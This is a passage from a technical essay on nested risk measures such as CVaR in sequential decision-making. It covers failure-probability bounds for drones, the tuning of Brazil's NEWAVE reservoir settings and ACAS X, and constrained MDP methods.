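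Going the other way, to a nested score that never falls below a total-outcome CVaR, requires more caution. Iancu and colleagues describe the lowest coherent nested objective that meets this condition. For a level of 5%, it assumes the worst case from any point in the mission whose probability, judged at the start, was 95% or less. On the detour, this covers both the calm state, with a probability of 90%, and the windy one, so any failure still possible after the wind report would count as certain. The paper recommends objectives that become more cautious in this way to regulators who want a safe nested substitute for CVaR. That may suit a bank with a few reporting dates, but a drone that takes a hundred decisions in variable weather would spend most of the mission planning for the worst case.

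Iancu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to compute the tightest factor for converting between an arbitrary nested measure and an arbitrary total-outcome one. A fast method would therefore also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. They show this by turning an old puzzle, whether some subset of a list of whole numbers adds up to a given total, into a question about conversion factors. Computing the factors is hard even with a single time step and with measures that depend only on the distribution of the cost.

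CVaR is easier to handle because the formula above gives the factor that limits how far the nested score can exceed the total-outcome CVaR. For trees in which every step has N equally likely results, an algorithm gives the opposite factor, which limits how far the nested score can fall below that CVaR. With T steps, the algorithm's running time grows like N to the power T², which is already 2^100 for two results per step and ten steps.

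These hardness results are less discouraging for safety than they look, because the factors have to hold for every possible cost. The auditor has only one policy and one failure indicator, and can quickly compute the bounds above for them.

### The score as a certainty equivalent

Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014), in *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*, interpret the final value of a nested objective as a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the decision maker would accept in exchange for the uncertain result. They offer this interpretation in reply to critics who complain that nobody can say what the number means. They prove it for any one-step criterion that never prefers a payoff that is worse in every case, rises by exactly the amount of any sure addition, and assigns zero to a payoff of zero.

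Their setting is investment, so higher scores are better. In their example, an investor can keep money safe or buy an asset that doubles or halves in value each period, with equal probability. The investor's criterion is half the average wealth plus half the average wealth over the worst 5% of cases. For one unit of money in the risky asset over one period, this is half of 1.25 plus half of 0.5, or 0.875. The gamble is therefore worth a sure 0.875 to the investor, who prefers to keep the full unit safe.

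Over two periods in the risky asset, the recursion first replaces each possible second period with its sure equivalent, which is 1.75 if the money doubled in the first period and 0.4375 if it halved. It then values the gamble between these two amounts in the same way, which gives a nested score of 0.766. The same criterion applied once to final wealth, which averages 1.56, gives 0.906.

A criterion with these properties gives a sure amount m a score of m, so any score is its own certainty equivalent. A person can therefore judge a score by deciding whether they would exchange the risk for that sure amount. For the detour, the nested score of 1.0 means that the agent treats a 1% risk of losing the drone as no better than losing it for certain. Few operators would agree, and those who don't will know before any test flight that this objective does not express their preferences.

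When costs are in money, an auditor can also compare the score with an insurance premium or the operator's reserves. But a certainty equivalent describes what an agent would pay to avoid a risk, so the auditor still needs the bounds to draw conclusions about how often missions fail.

### Scores that include other costs

Designers usually add energy, delay and damage to the score. Suppose that no mission has a negative total cost and that every failed mission costs at least K. The nested score is at least the average cost, and the average cost is at least K times the failure probability, so

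p ≤ v/K

Markov's inequality bounds the probability of mission failure, with the nested score used in place of the average. If a crash carries a penalty of at least 10,000 and the score is 50, at most 0.5% of missions fail.

Everyday costs weaken the bound. If every mission uses at least 40 units of energy, then even a drone that never crashed would score at least 40, and the bound could never fall below 0.4%. The remedy is to subtract the cost that is certain to arise. If every mission costs at least m, then

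p ≤ (v − m)/(K − m)

which in this case is 10/9,960, or about 0.1%. If every step uses CVaR at level α, the designer can go further and put (v − m)/(K − m) in place of v in the sharper bound for failure indicators. At α = 5%, the ceiling drops to about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

Rewards need more care because they count as negative costs. For example, suppose a drone's mission is a single step that earns 200 for a delivery, but 0.1% of missions end in a crash that costs 10,000. Crashes make up 2% of the worst 5% of outcomes and successful deliveries the other 98%, so the score is 0.02 × 10,000 − 0.98 × 200 = 4. Dividing this score by 10,000 would give an upper bound of 0.04% on the failure rate, when the true rate is 0.1%. With m = −200, the corrected bound is 204/10,200, or 2%, and the sharper version gives 0.101%.

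The correction is valid only if the total cost has a lower bound. If the drone can collect rewards without limit, there is no lower bound, and we can't conclude anything about failures from the score alone.

### Discounting

Many designers discount later costs, multiplying by a further factor γ, slightly below 1, for each later step. In the version that Bäuerle and Glauner study, the recursion applies the risk measure to the current step's cost plus γ times the value of the next state. When the mission has no fixed end, discounting helps keep the score finite, and under Bäuerle and Glauner's conditions a single rule for choosing actions is then optimal at every step.

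The nested score also gives less weight to late failures. With γ = 0.99, a failure 200 steps into the mission counts for 0.99^200, or 13% of a failure at the start. If the drone reaches the 4% crossing after 400 uneventful steps, its nested score is 0.8 × 0.99^400 = 0.014, and the bound p ≤ v would put the failure probability at no more than 1.4%, below the actual 4%.

If no mission lasts longer than H steps, the auditor can repair the bound by dividing the score by γ^H. For γ = 0.99 and 200 steps, this multiplies the score by about 7.5. For 1,000 steps the factor is about 23,000, which would leave hardly any score low enough to be useful.

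An auditor should also ask when the discounting starts. Bäuerle and Glauner point out that a value computed partway through the mission can be discounted from that moment or from the mission's start, and that the two versions differ by a factor equal to the discount accumulated so far. At step 200, one is 7.5 times the other.

The agent's behaviour may change too. If hovering is safe and carries no penalty, a drone can halve its discounted score by waiting 69 steps before it attempts the crossing, even though it remains just as likely to crash.

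### Estimated scores

The bounds apply to the exact nested score of the policy that will fly. For large problems, designers usually have only an estimate, often from a neural network trained to predict the risk-adjusted value of each state. Raising every later value by a fixed amount raises the present score by the same amount, so errors can add up from step to step. If the network's value for each state can be as much as e below what the recursion would give from the network's own values one step later, the starting score can be too low by T × e over T steps. With an error of 0.00002 per step, the total over 100 steps could reach 0.002, which is as large as the score needed to prove a cap of 1 in 10,000.

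Designers could instead estimate the score from simulated missions, but a nested score requires many more simulations than a failure probability. To estimate the failure probability, they fly the simulated drone many times and count the crashes. To estimate a nested score, they have to simulate several next states, then several continuations from each of those to find its risk-adjusted value, and so on. With ten continuations at each of ten steps, the tree has ten billion branches.

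*Multistage Conditional Compositional Optimization* (Şen, Hu and Kuhn, 2026) analyses this growth for a broad class of nested objectives that includes the nested entropic measure. If the functions in the nest have kinks, the number of simulated histories that the plain method needs for an error of size ε grows like ε^(−2T). With ten steps (T = 10), halving the error then takes about a million times as many histories. If the functions are smooth, the number grows like ε^(−(T+1)), and halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many.

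Şen and colleagues avoid most of this computation by combining many small trees with a few large ones that correct the small ones' errors. The number of histories their method needs grows like ε^(−2), with additional logarithmic factors when there are kinks. Apart from those factors, halving the error takes about four times as many histories, the same rate as for counting crashes. The logarithmic factors still increase with the number of steps, and a drone may take thousands of steps.

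Sampling also tends to make a CVaR estimate too low. If the drone fails with probability 5% from some state, the exact CVaR at 5% for that state is 1. A designer who simulates 20 continuations from there has a 36% chance of seeing no failure and estimating the CVaR as 0. Otherwise the estimate is 1, so it averages 0.64. In a nested score, the estimates at earlier steps are computed from these low values, and sampling at those steps tends to lower them further. If too few continuations were simulated, the score may be too low for an auditor to use as a ceiling on the failure probability.

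### Costs that do not match the failure

Every bound so far assumes that each mission the regulator would count as failed has a cost of at least 1, or at least K. Designers often train on a substitute cost that is easier to compute, such as a penalty for flying within two metres of a power line. A drone that loses a motor and falls into a field far from the line adds nothing to the score. The auditor can still bound the probability of the events that the penalty covers, but needs separate evidence for all other failures.

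The mismatch is wider in language models, where researchers have also begun to apply nested risk. In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) treat writing a response as a mission in which each step adds one token, a word or part of a word. The state is the user's prompt together with the response so far. They train the model on pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer, and try to stop it from drifting too far from a reference model, usually the same model before this training. Existing methods penalise the average drift. Zhang and colleagues start from a nested objective and derive a penalty that applies CVaR or the entropic measure to the drift at each token and sums the results over the response.

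They tested the method on GPT-2 Large and on two Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, all very small by current standards. In most tests, models trained with the method drifted less than those trained with existing methods and were at least as good at telling which response people had preferred.

However, the penalty measures drift from the reference model, and a response can be harmful without drifting. If the reference model would readily have explained how to make a weapon, the trained model can give the same explanation without penalty. An unusual but harmless phrase can also incur a large penalty. To cap the probability of dangerous instructions, a regulator would need a failure indicator equal to 1 for each response that contains them, and a low drift penalty does not bound the average of that indicator.

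## Tuning an objective until outcomes meet the target

When the bounds on a nested score are too loose to show that a drone meets its cap, the designers can tune the objective's parameters instead of interpreting the score. They pick a setting, compute the best policy for it, simulate that policy, and count the failures. If there are too many, they change the setting and repeat. The designers use the objective only to generate candidate policies, and the auditor relies on the simulated failure rate as evidence. Brazil's electricity planners tune a nested objective this way, and the engineers behind an aircraft collision-avoidance system have done the same with a plain average.

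Let θ stand for the settings and π_θ for the policy that is best under them. The designers look for

the θ with the lowest running cost, among those for which π_θ has E[F] ≤ 0.0001

or whatever cap the regulator has set. In practice they go through five steps:

1. Fix the outcome to measure and its target, in the regulator's units.
2. Choose a range of settings and compute the best policy for each.
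3. Simulate every policy, preferably in a more detailed model than the one that produced it.
4. Compare the outcomes with the target and try new settings where none will do.
5. Freeze the chosen setting and test its policy on scenarios that played no part in the choice.

### Dials that turn the wrong way

The search is easy if more caution always means fewer failures. This holds when the designers minimise a plain average, C + w × p, where C is the average running cost, p the mission failure probability and w the penalty for a failure. Take two penalties, w₁ < w₂, and let their best policies have costs C₁ and C₂ and failure probabilities p₁ and p₂. Each policy is the best one for its own penalty, so

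C₁ + w₁p₁ ≤ C₂ + w₁p₂ and C₂ + w₂p₂ ≤ C₁ + w₂p₁

Adding the two inequalities gives (w₂ − w₁)(p₂ − p₁) ≤ 0, so p₂ cannot exceed p₁. The designers can raise the penalty until the drone meets its cap.

With nested CVaR, a more cautious level can raise the failure rate. The drone from the earlier example can take a direct route with a 4% risk of failure, or a detour with a 10% chance of strong wind and, if the wind is strong, a 10% risk of failure. For levels α between 10% and 100%, the nested scores are 0.04/α for the direct route and (0.1/α)² for the detour, and the agent picks the route with the lower score. At α = 30% the scores are 0.133 and 0.111, so the agent takes the detour and fails on 1% of missions. If a designer who wants more caution lowers α to 20%, the scores become 0.2 and 0.25, so the agent takes the direct route and fails on 4% of missions. Designers using a nested objective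 therefore have to simulate settings across the whole range.

Tuning even a well-behaved parameter can reach only the policies that are optimal at some setting. Suppose an agent minimizes cost plus w times the probability of failure, and can choose among three policies with costs of 0, 6 and 10 that fail on 4%, 2% and 0% of missions. If failures are capped at 2%, the second policy meets the cap at the lowest cost. But it beats the first only if w is above 300 and the third only if w is below 200, so it isn't optimal for any w. Designers who tune w to meet the cap therefore get the third policy, at a cost of 10.

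### Brazil's reservoirs

Hydropower made up about 61% of Brazil's electricity in 2024, according to *Assessing the Optimistic Bias in the Natural Inflow Forecasts* (Brigatto, Street and colleagues, 2024). Planners must decide how much water to keep. If they burn fuel in thermal power plants now, they save water, but the fuel is wasted if heavy rain follows. If they use the water and the rains fail, the country may run short of electricity, as it did in 2001, when the government rationed it.

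NEWAVE, developed by Brazil's electric energy research centre, CEPEL, works out a policy for this choice, month by month over several years. It previously minimised average cost. Maceira, Marzano and colleagues (2014), in *Application of CVaR risk aversion approach in the expansion and operation planning*, report that the official version has included CVaR since September 2013, and that this version is used to operate power plants, set the spot price of electricity and plan new plants.

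The technical committee that now reviews the settings gives the objective in CT PMO/PLD's *Avaliação do nível de aversão ao risco nos modelos computacionais* (2025) as

(1 − λ) × E[total operating cost] + λ × CVaR_α[total operating cost]

Here α is the share of worst scenarios that get extra weight, and λ sets how much of the objective depends on them. Brazilian planners write the pair in percent, so (15,40) means α = 15% and λ = 40%.

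The program applies CVaR stage by stage, although its formula looks like a total-outcome objective. According to *Notas técnicas referentes ao projeto NEWAVE emitidas em 2012 e 2013* (2013), by the program's developer, CEPEL, the program solves the problem for every inflow scenario at each monthly stage, picks out the costliest share α, and gives those scenarios extra weight when it estimates the future cost of using water. CEPEL warns that α therefore lacks its usual meaning, the worst share of scenarios over the whole horizon. With CVaR alone (λ = 100%), the level compounds to α^T over T stages. CEPEL (2016) confirms that the version in official use puts the extra weight on the critical inflows at each stage.

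It is easy to miscalculate how per-stage probabilities compound. CEPEL's own note gives about 1.6% for 25% per stage over four stages, but that is the figure for three stages, and the figure for four is 0.4%. The note also equates 97.5% per stage with 5% over 60 stages, but 97.5% compounds to 22%. A 5% probability over 60 stages corresponds to about 95.1% per stage.

The mix with the average softens the effect. At one stage, a scenario's probability can grow by a factor of at most

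(1 − λ) + λ/α

which is 3.27 for (15,40). NEWAVE uses 20 inflow scenarios per stage, according to CPAMP's *NEWAVE Híbrido e Calibração do CVaR* (2024), a report by the government's standing committee on these models. At α = 15%, the worst three of the 20 each count for 16.3% instead of 5%, and the other seventeen count for 3% each.

The factors multiply over a year. If the monthly draws are independent, the probability that every month's draw is among its worst three is about 1 in 8 billion. The objective weights such a year as if its probability were about 1 in 5,000. A regulator can't tell from either figure how likely a shortage is under the resulting policy, so the planners have to simulate the policy.

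### The test for 2027

For the 2027 settings, CT PMO/PLD compared five pairs: (15,30), (15,35), (15,40), (15,45) and (15,50). The middle one was already in force. The committee ran each pair through the twelve months of 2026 in four droughts, which combined two levels of inflow with two starting points:

| | Reservoirs start as in January 2021 (low) | Reservoirs start as in January 2025 (well filled) |
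|---|---|---|
| Inflow at 60% of the long-term average | Very dry year, little in reserve | Very dry year, good reserve |
| Inflow at 80% of the long-term average | Dry year, little in reserve | Dry year, good reserve |

The target came from the grid operator's reference storage curves. Each curve shows how much water the reservoirs must hold each month for the country to get through a severe dry season with a given amount of thermal generation. The green curve assumes average thermal generation of about 10,100 megawatts (MW), the yellow curve 14,700 MW, and the red curve 19,600 MW, with every thermal plant running. To choose the severe season, the operator ranks 2,000 synthetic inflow scenarios by the energy that the Paraná river's reservoirs would receive from May to November, and applies CVaR at 1%. The target therefore includes its own risk measure, which the operator applies once to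 a whole season.

For each simulated month, the committee CT PMO/PLD read off the curves how much thermal generation was required at the current storage. Halfway between green and yellow, for example, this would be about 12,400 MW, based on the yearly averages. The committee then took the thermal generation that the models had scheduled on cost grounds over the year, divided it by the total that the curves required, and averaged this ratio over the four droughts. A pair passed if the average reached 100%.

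The first pair to pass was (15,35), just above 100%. The pair in force, (15,40), reached about 106%.

These percentages are ratios of generation to a requirement. They do not directly measure the probability of a shortage, and nobody assigned probabilities to the four droughts. The ratio also lets a surplus in one month offset a deficit in another, and averaging lets a surplus in one drought offset a deficit in another. In the two droughts that start with well-filled reservoirs, storage stayed above the curves all year. The formula then sets the requirement equal to the scheduled generation, up to the green curve's limit, so the ratios for those droughts cannot fall below 100%. Ratios of 110%, 110%, 90% and 90% would average 100%, although the system would have fallen short in both droughts that began with low reservoirs.

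The choice of λ still had large effects. In a companion set of simulations without emergency orders for extra thermal generation, CT PMO/PLD found that results varied most with λ in the very dry year that began with a good reserve. Raising λ from 30% to 50% in that case increased average thermal generation by about 4,500 MW and left the reservoirs about 12 percentage points fuller. In the committee's tariff study, the annual cost to be recovered from consumers differed by about R$16.8 billion between these two settings. The difference was R$4.6 billion when the same very dry year began with low reservoirs.

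Raising λ should increase caution and therefore the marginal cost of electricity, but it did not always do so. In the very dry year with low reservoirs, raising λ from 35% to 40% lowered the average marginal cost in the Southeast by R$34 per megawatt-hour. This reversal is small compared with the overall trend and may have occurred because the computation had not fully converged.

On 10 June 2026 the government's electricity monitoring committee kept (15,40) for operation and prices in 2027, according to *CMSE define os parâmetros do nível de aversão ao risco*, an announcement by the Ministry of Mines and Energy (MME). The committee had asked in December 2025 for settings that preserved the existing attitude to risk, so it was not decisive that a less cautious pair also passed. MME cites several years of falling charges for out-of-merit generation and other system services, and the value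 of leaving the settings unchanged long enough to observe their effects. These reasons are sensible, but they rest on experience with the whole system, and an auditor could not have derived them from the values 15 and 40.

### Two pairs for the same caution

For planning new power plants, the monitoring committee kept a different pair, (25,35). MME considers the two pairs equivalent because the planners use them in different versions of NEWAVE.

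The older version groups hydropower plants into a dozen equivalent reservoirs. Since January 2025, the operator and the electricity market have used a hybrid version that represents plants individually for the first twelve months. CPAMP's review of the hybrid model therefore included a recalibration, and (15,40) replaced (25,35) when the new version came into use.

The changes in the official pair since 2013 look like a steady rise in caution. CPAMP approved (50,25) as the first one, and Abraceel, an association of electricity traders, records the committee's choice of (50,40) for use from May 2017. Among the pairs in official use have been:

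| Pair (α, λ) | Official use | Largest factor at one stage |
|---|---|---|
| (50,25) | From September 2013 | 1.25 |
| (50,40) | From May 2017 | 1.40 |
| (25,35) | From 2023, and still for planning new plants | 2.05 |
| (15,40) | From January 2025, for operation and prices | 3.27 |

Brazil's planners chose the new pair for January 2025 to keep the behaviour about the same. Judged by the last column alone, Brazil would appear to have become much more cautious, because the largest factor for a whole year of inflows, over twelve stages, rises from about 5,500 to about 1.5 million.

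CT PMO/PLD tested this by comparing the old version, run with (25,35), against the hybrid version, run with each of the five new pairs. With (15,40), average thermal generation came within 250 MW of the old version's in all four droughts, and final storage came within two percentage points. No other pair matched as well overall. Prices agreed less closely, and in the very dry year with low reservoirs, the average marginal cost in the Southeast was R$107 per megawatt-hour lower in the hybrid version. Whether the two versions are equivalent therefore depends on which outcome matters, and a company that sells power at the spot price might not accept that they are.

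Different values of α and λ can also give similar results within one model version. CT PMO/PLD tried α at 15%, 20% and 25%, with five values of λ for each. For a dry spell starting in July 2026, the (α, λ) pairs (15,40), (20,40) and (25,45) all gave thermal costs close to those of the current setting, although their largest factors are 3.27, 2.6 and 2.35. The committee concludes that planners can fix α and tune λ alone. This simplifies the search, but it also means that readers can learn very little from a published α of 15% until they know λ, the model version and the simulated results.

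### Nine rounds of tuning for ACAS X

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system of many hand-written rules that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) describe the tuning of a successor, ACAS X, for the FAA. They note that the last revision of TCAS took nearly six years, though it made only a small number of changes.

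ACAS X works from a table computed by dynamic programming. The objective is the average total cost, with no nested risk measure. The developers assign a cost to each near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They also assign smaller costs to starting an alert, strengthening it and reversing its direction, and a small reward to ending one.

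The ratio between two of these costs is the number of extra alerts the system should issue to prevent one near collision. It does not predict how many alerts or near collisions will occur, because that depends on how often aircraft meet, how they move and how pilots respond. The developers therefore ran simulations, as in Brazil.

The developers of ACAS X tuned it in nine rounds over fifteen months. To measure safety, they generated millions of encounters from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data. To see how often the system would disturb normal traffic, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that monitoring equipment had recorded in 21 busy airport areas. After each round, experts listed where ACAS X did worse than TCAS, ranked these faults, and changed existing costs in the objective or added new ones.

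The main safety measure was the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In the last round, ACAS X had a risk ratio of 1.48%, about 59% lower than TCAS's 3.60%.

Comparing ACAS X with a target per flight hour requires the encounter rate as well as the risk ratio. If unprotected aircraft had one near collision in 100,000 flight hours, ACAS X would reduce the rate to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and TCAS to 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. With a different encounter rate, the same risk ratios would give different failure rates per hour.

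All nine versions were much safer than TCAS by this measure, including the first, which was plainly unfit to fly. The first version reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The developers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. By the last round, ACAS X reversed about two-thirds less often than TCAS and issued at most half as many alerts. But it strengthened its alerts 6% more often than TCAS, because it starts with the mildest instruction that should be enough.

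This is good evidence for tuning as a method, because the developers saw bad behaviour in simulation, traced it to a cost in the objective, and removed it by changing that cost. It also shows that a single target can miss such behaviour, since a regulator who had asked only for a risk ratio below that of TCAS would have accepted the first version.

Holland and colleagues expected work on international standards to begin in October 2013, after a flight test that August with twelve encounter scenarios. They also planned stress tests, simulations with live pilots and a wider range of pilot response models. In 2018, RTCA, a US body that writes standards for aircraft electronics, published DO-385, a standard for the airliner version.

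### Forecasts that are too hopeful

Errors in the simulation used for tuning carry over to the tuned setting. Brigatto and colleagues tested the official Brazilian inflow forecasts on data from January 2011 to September 2024, giving the forecasting model only the inflows observed up to each date. In the Southeast, the forecasts were too high by an average of 1.28 gigawatts one month ahead and 6.73 gigawatts 24 months ahead. For comparison, Brazil consumed about 80 gigawatts on average in 2024.

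The forecasting model uses records back to 1931 and assumes that inflows soon return to their long-term average, but in the past decade they mostly have not. Repeating the last observed value for the same calendar month would have cut the bias over two years in the Southeast by about two-thirds.

When rainfall forecasts are too high, a planning program undervalues stored water and schedules its use too soon. In 2021, a drought year, the operator had to run thermal plants that the models had not scheduled, at a cost of more than R$19 billion. Brigatto and colleagues suspect the forecasts contributed but have not yet isolated their effect on the system's actual operation.

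A cautious setting can partly offset an optimistic forecast, but then nobody knows how much of λ reflects the country's attitude to risk and how much compensates for the forecasting model. If the planners corrected the forecasts and kept (15,40), the program would save more water and burn more fuel than it does now, even though nobody had decided to be more careful.

The four droughts in the 2027 test give some protection, because they impose low inflows whatever inflows the program forecasts. But the milder ones are not very severe by recent standards. According to MME, inflow across the national grid was 84% of the long-term average in May 2026, close to the 80% used in the "dry" scenarios.

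For ACAS X, the corresponding assumptions concern sensors and pilots. Holland and colleagues simulated errors in the tracking of other aircraft using the standard international models of surveillance noise, and they also used a standard model of pilot response. The risk ratio of 1.48% depends on how accurate those models are. If real pilots hesitate more often than the model assumes, or a sensor fails in a way the noise model omits, further tuning against the same simulation cannot correct for it. Drone designers face the same problem with wind gusts or sun glare in a camera.

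### Choosing the lucky setting

Repeated tuning can also select a policy that passes its test by luck. Suppose the cap is 1 failure in 10,000 missions, and a designer tries 20 settings that all have a true failure probability of 3 in 10,000. The designer simulates 10,000 separate missions for each. Each setting has a 5% chance of recording no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 records none is 64%. The designer is then likely to pick a setting that had no failures in simulation but has a true failure rate three times the cap.

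The remedy is to test the chosen policy on new missions, where any luck it had during tuning gives it no advantage. If it fails and the designer resumes tuning, the next candidate needs another new set of missions. The number of missions each test requires is a separate problem, and a serious one when failures are rare.

The ACAS X developers used a European encounter model for additional safety checks and inspected hundreds of individual encounters by hand. However, they measured the published reductions in alerts and reversals on the same recorded encounters that they had used to guide the nine rounds of tuning. Luck probably contributed little to these reductions, because there were more than 100,000 encounters and only a few cost parameters. A neural network with millions of adjustable weights could fit its test scenarios much more closely.

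Brazil's test has only four scenarios, all uniform droughts, so limited coverage is a bigger problem than luck. A pair that copes with these droughts might do worse in a year that begins wet and turns dry in August.

### Settings that lapse

When the model changes, the same setting can correspond to a different degree of caution, even if the real system stays the same. With nested objectives, changing the length of a time step may be enough to cause this.

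Take a mission whose total cost varies with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose that the variation comes from many small, independent disturbances that follow a normal distribution, and that the agent cannot influence them. CVaR at 5% of the total cost is then 20.6 above the average, however finely the designers divide the mission. Nested CVaR at 5% adds up the CVaR of every step. With n equal steps, each has a standard deviation of 10/√n, so the nested score exceeds the average by

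n × 2.06 × 10/√n = 20.6 × √n

The margin is 20.6 for one step, 41 for four and 206 for a hundred. An engineer who upgrades the drone's planner from one decision per minute to one per second multiplies the margin by almost eight without changing α. The planner may then reject missions that it used to accept, or choose a different route with a higher failure probability, as in the detour example. A total-outcome objective avoids this problem, though other changes to the model can still affect it.

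More such changes are coming in Brazil. When the monitoring committee kept (15,40), it also asked for a timetable of improvements to the models, including a shorter planning horizon, a review of which past inflows to use, weekly updates of the future-cost estimates and an hourly representation of hydropower units. Any of these could make (15,40) too cautious or not cautious enough. The planners already review the settings every year, and CT PMO/PLD reports the version number of every program it ran. A drone's safety case should be at least as specific, tying the approved setting to one version of the model, simulator and training software and stating which changes require the designers to tune again.

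### A penalty that regained its meaning

Designers can sometimes avoid part of the tuning by changing the objective so that its parameters can be interpreted again. CEPEL did this with the risk aversion surface, another safeguard for the reservoirs, which sets minimum combinations of storage during the dry season and penalizes shortfalls. In principle, the penalty has a natural value, such as the unit cost of the most expensive thermal plant.

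The original version charged the penalty in every month with a shortfall. If the reservoirs stayed low for five months in a row, the charges added up and drove the marginal cost of electricity far too high. The engineers then had to tune the penalty. CEPEL reports that tuning it was difficult, that the right value depended on the state of the system at the time, and that the penalty lost its intuitive meaning.

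CEPEL solved this by penalising only the largest shortfall of the year, once. The program must then track the worst shortfall so far, so CEPEL added it to the state. This augmented state makes the problem larger, but the penalty now applies to an outcome of the whole season, and the engineers can set it from the price of fuel. Brazil's planners now treat the reservoirs' minimum operating volumes the same way. They penalise only the largest violation, usually at the end of November, at the running cost of the most expensive plant in the study.

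## Training the agent on the mission-level target itself

CEPEL's penalty became meaningful again once the program applied it to the outcome of a whole season. Designers can go further and train the agent directly on the quantity the regulator limits. How hard this is depends mostly on how the target defines failure. If failure is an event, such as a crash, the problem is barely harder than minimising an average cost, but if it depends on a sum, such as total energy used, the agent has to keep a running total.

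### Failure as an event

When a crash ends the mission, the model needs a crashed state that the drone never leaves. For a fixed policy, let p(t, s) be the probability that a drone in state s at step t will have crashed by the end of the mission. After the last step, p is 1 in the crashed state and 0 in every other state. Before that,

p(t, s) = E[ p(t+1, s′) ]

where s′ is the random next state under the policy's action. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, prove the mirror image of this formula, for the probability of staying safe. It is Bellman's recursion with a plain average, so it needs no risk measure. To find the safest policy, the computer picks the action with the lowest average in each state.

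For example, suppose each step in calm air has a 0.1% chance of a crash and a 10% chance that gusts begin. Each step in gusts has a 1% chance of a crash and a 50% chance that the gusts continue. With one step left, p is 0.1% in calm air and 1% in gusts. With two steps left, p is 0.1% + 10% × 1% + 89.9% × 0.1%, or about 0.29%, in calm air and 1% + 50% × 1% + 49% × 0.1%, or about 1.55%, in gusts.

The 1.55% is the conditional probability of failure, given gusts with two steps to go. The recursion computes this probability for every state, so an auditor can check both the conditional limits and the mission target from the same table. This weakens the case for a nested objective, whose main advantage for conditional limits was that it reassesses the remaining risk in every state.

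### The most reward within a failure limit

The safest policy may be to stay on the ground, so operators usually want the policy with the most reward (or the lowest running cost) among those with E[F] ≤ Δ, where Δ is the regulator's cap. This problem is a constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard ways to solve it.

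One method is linear programming, where the unknowns are the frequencies with which the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Expected reward and failure probability are both weighted sums of these frequencies, and the rules that tie each state's visits to the visits before it are linear equations in them. A standard solver finds the best frequencies, and the designer computes the policy from them.

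The other method charges a penalty w for each failure and adjusts w until the policy meets the cap, as in the tuning of a plain average. On its own, this method can never select the middle of the three earlier policies, which cost 0, 6 and 10 and fail on 4%, 2% and 0% of missions. But a drone that tosses a fair coin before take-off to choose between the first and third policies also fails on 2% of missions, so it meets the cap at an average cost of 5 instead of the middle policy's 6.

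*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) proves that a mixture of at most two non-random policies is always enough. An auditor may still object to choosing between them by coin flip, because half of the missions fly with a 4% risk and the operator knows which ones before take-off. A regulator who limits the risk of a given flight, as the FAA does for some hidden failures, would have good reason to reject the mixture and accept the policy with a cost of 6.

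Kushwaha and colleagues' general formulation discounts future costs, so it limits a discounted failure probability. This understates late failures, as a discounted nested score does. For a mission of fixed length, designers can avoid this by not discounting the failure cost.

Rare failures cause more trouble when the agent learns from simulated missions instead of a known model. With a true failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 1,000 missions contains no failure about nine times out of ten. In the remaining batches, the estimated rate is at least 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the cap. A program that adjusts w after every batch will lower it after most batches and raise it sharply after the others, whether or not the policy has changed. Designers need far larger batches, or a model in which they can compute the probability exactly.

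The same machinery can handle conditional limits for a few named states. Let H be 1 if the drone loses a motor during the mission and 0 otherwise, and let c be the limit. Then P(F = 1 | H = 1) ≤ c means

E[F × H] − c × E[H] ≤ 0

Both terms are plain averages, so this is one more linear constraint. The state needs to record whether the motor has failed, and the penalty method gives the agent a penalty of w for each crash after a motor failure and a bonus of c × w for each motor failure. The bonus is harmless if the agent cannot influence whether its motors fail. If the condition were strong wind instead of motor failure, the agent might collect bonuses by seeking out strong wind where it is easy to survive.

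### Failures that do not end the mission

A drone that strays into a no-fly zone has failed even if it flies out again, but its later position doesn't show this. Schmid and colleagues therefore add a binary variable to the state that starts at "safe" and changes permanently to "failed" at the first violation. The mission failure probability is then the probability that this variable is "failed" at the end, and ordinary dynamic programming works again. Wang and Gros had earlier solved the problem exactly by adding a whole function to the state, which is much harder to compute with.

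Schmid and colleagues find the right penalty by bisection. They start with one penalty that is too low and one that is high enough, then try the midpoint. If the midpoint is too low, it replaces the low penalty; otherwise, it replaces the high one. Each round halves their bound on the remaining error. In one test with a simulated vehicle, 20 rounds brought the result to within a millionth of the lowest possible cost.

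They compared their method with an earlier one by Ono and colleagues, which applies the penalty at every step the vehicle spends in the forbidden area. When both methods had to keep the vehicle safe with a probability of 60%, the new one had an average cost of 4,122 and the older one 5,822. In a simulated fishery where the stock had to stay above a minimum with a probability of 75%, the new method yielded 130 units of fish and the older one 122.

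Penalising every unsafe step can also favour the more dangerous policy. Schmid and colleagues give the example of a policy with a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first of three steps, and another with a 20% chance of becoming unsafe only at the last. If the first policy stays unsafe after failing, its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.3, while the second's is 0.2. The older method therefore ranks the second policy higher, however large the penalty, even though that policy is twice as likely to fail.

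Under the new method, the agent has no incentive to avoid further violations once the record reads "failed", because they can't make the record any worse. The simulated vehicle drove on through the forbidden area if that served its other objective better, and the fishery policy tried to catch whatever fish remained. Schmid and colleagues reasonably call such policies potentially "controversial". A cap on the mission failure probability doesn't restrict conduct after a failure, so a regulator who cares about a second violation has to limit it separately.

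Because positions and speeds vary continuously, these recursions need a grid, which becomes very large as variables are added. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) writes the same problem as a linear program in which a combination of simpler functions can replace the table of values. This reduces the computation, but the auditor then has to check how good the approximation is.

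### Splitting a risk budget among steps

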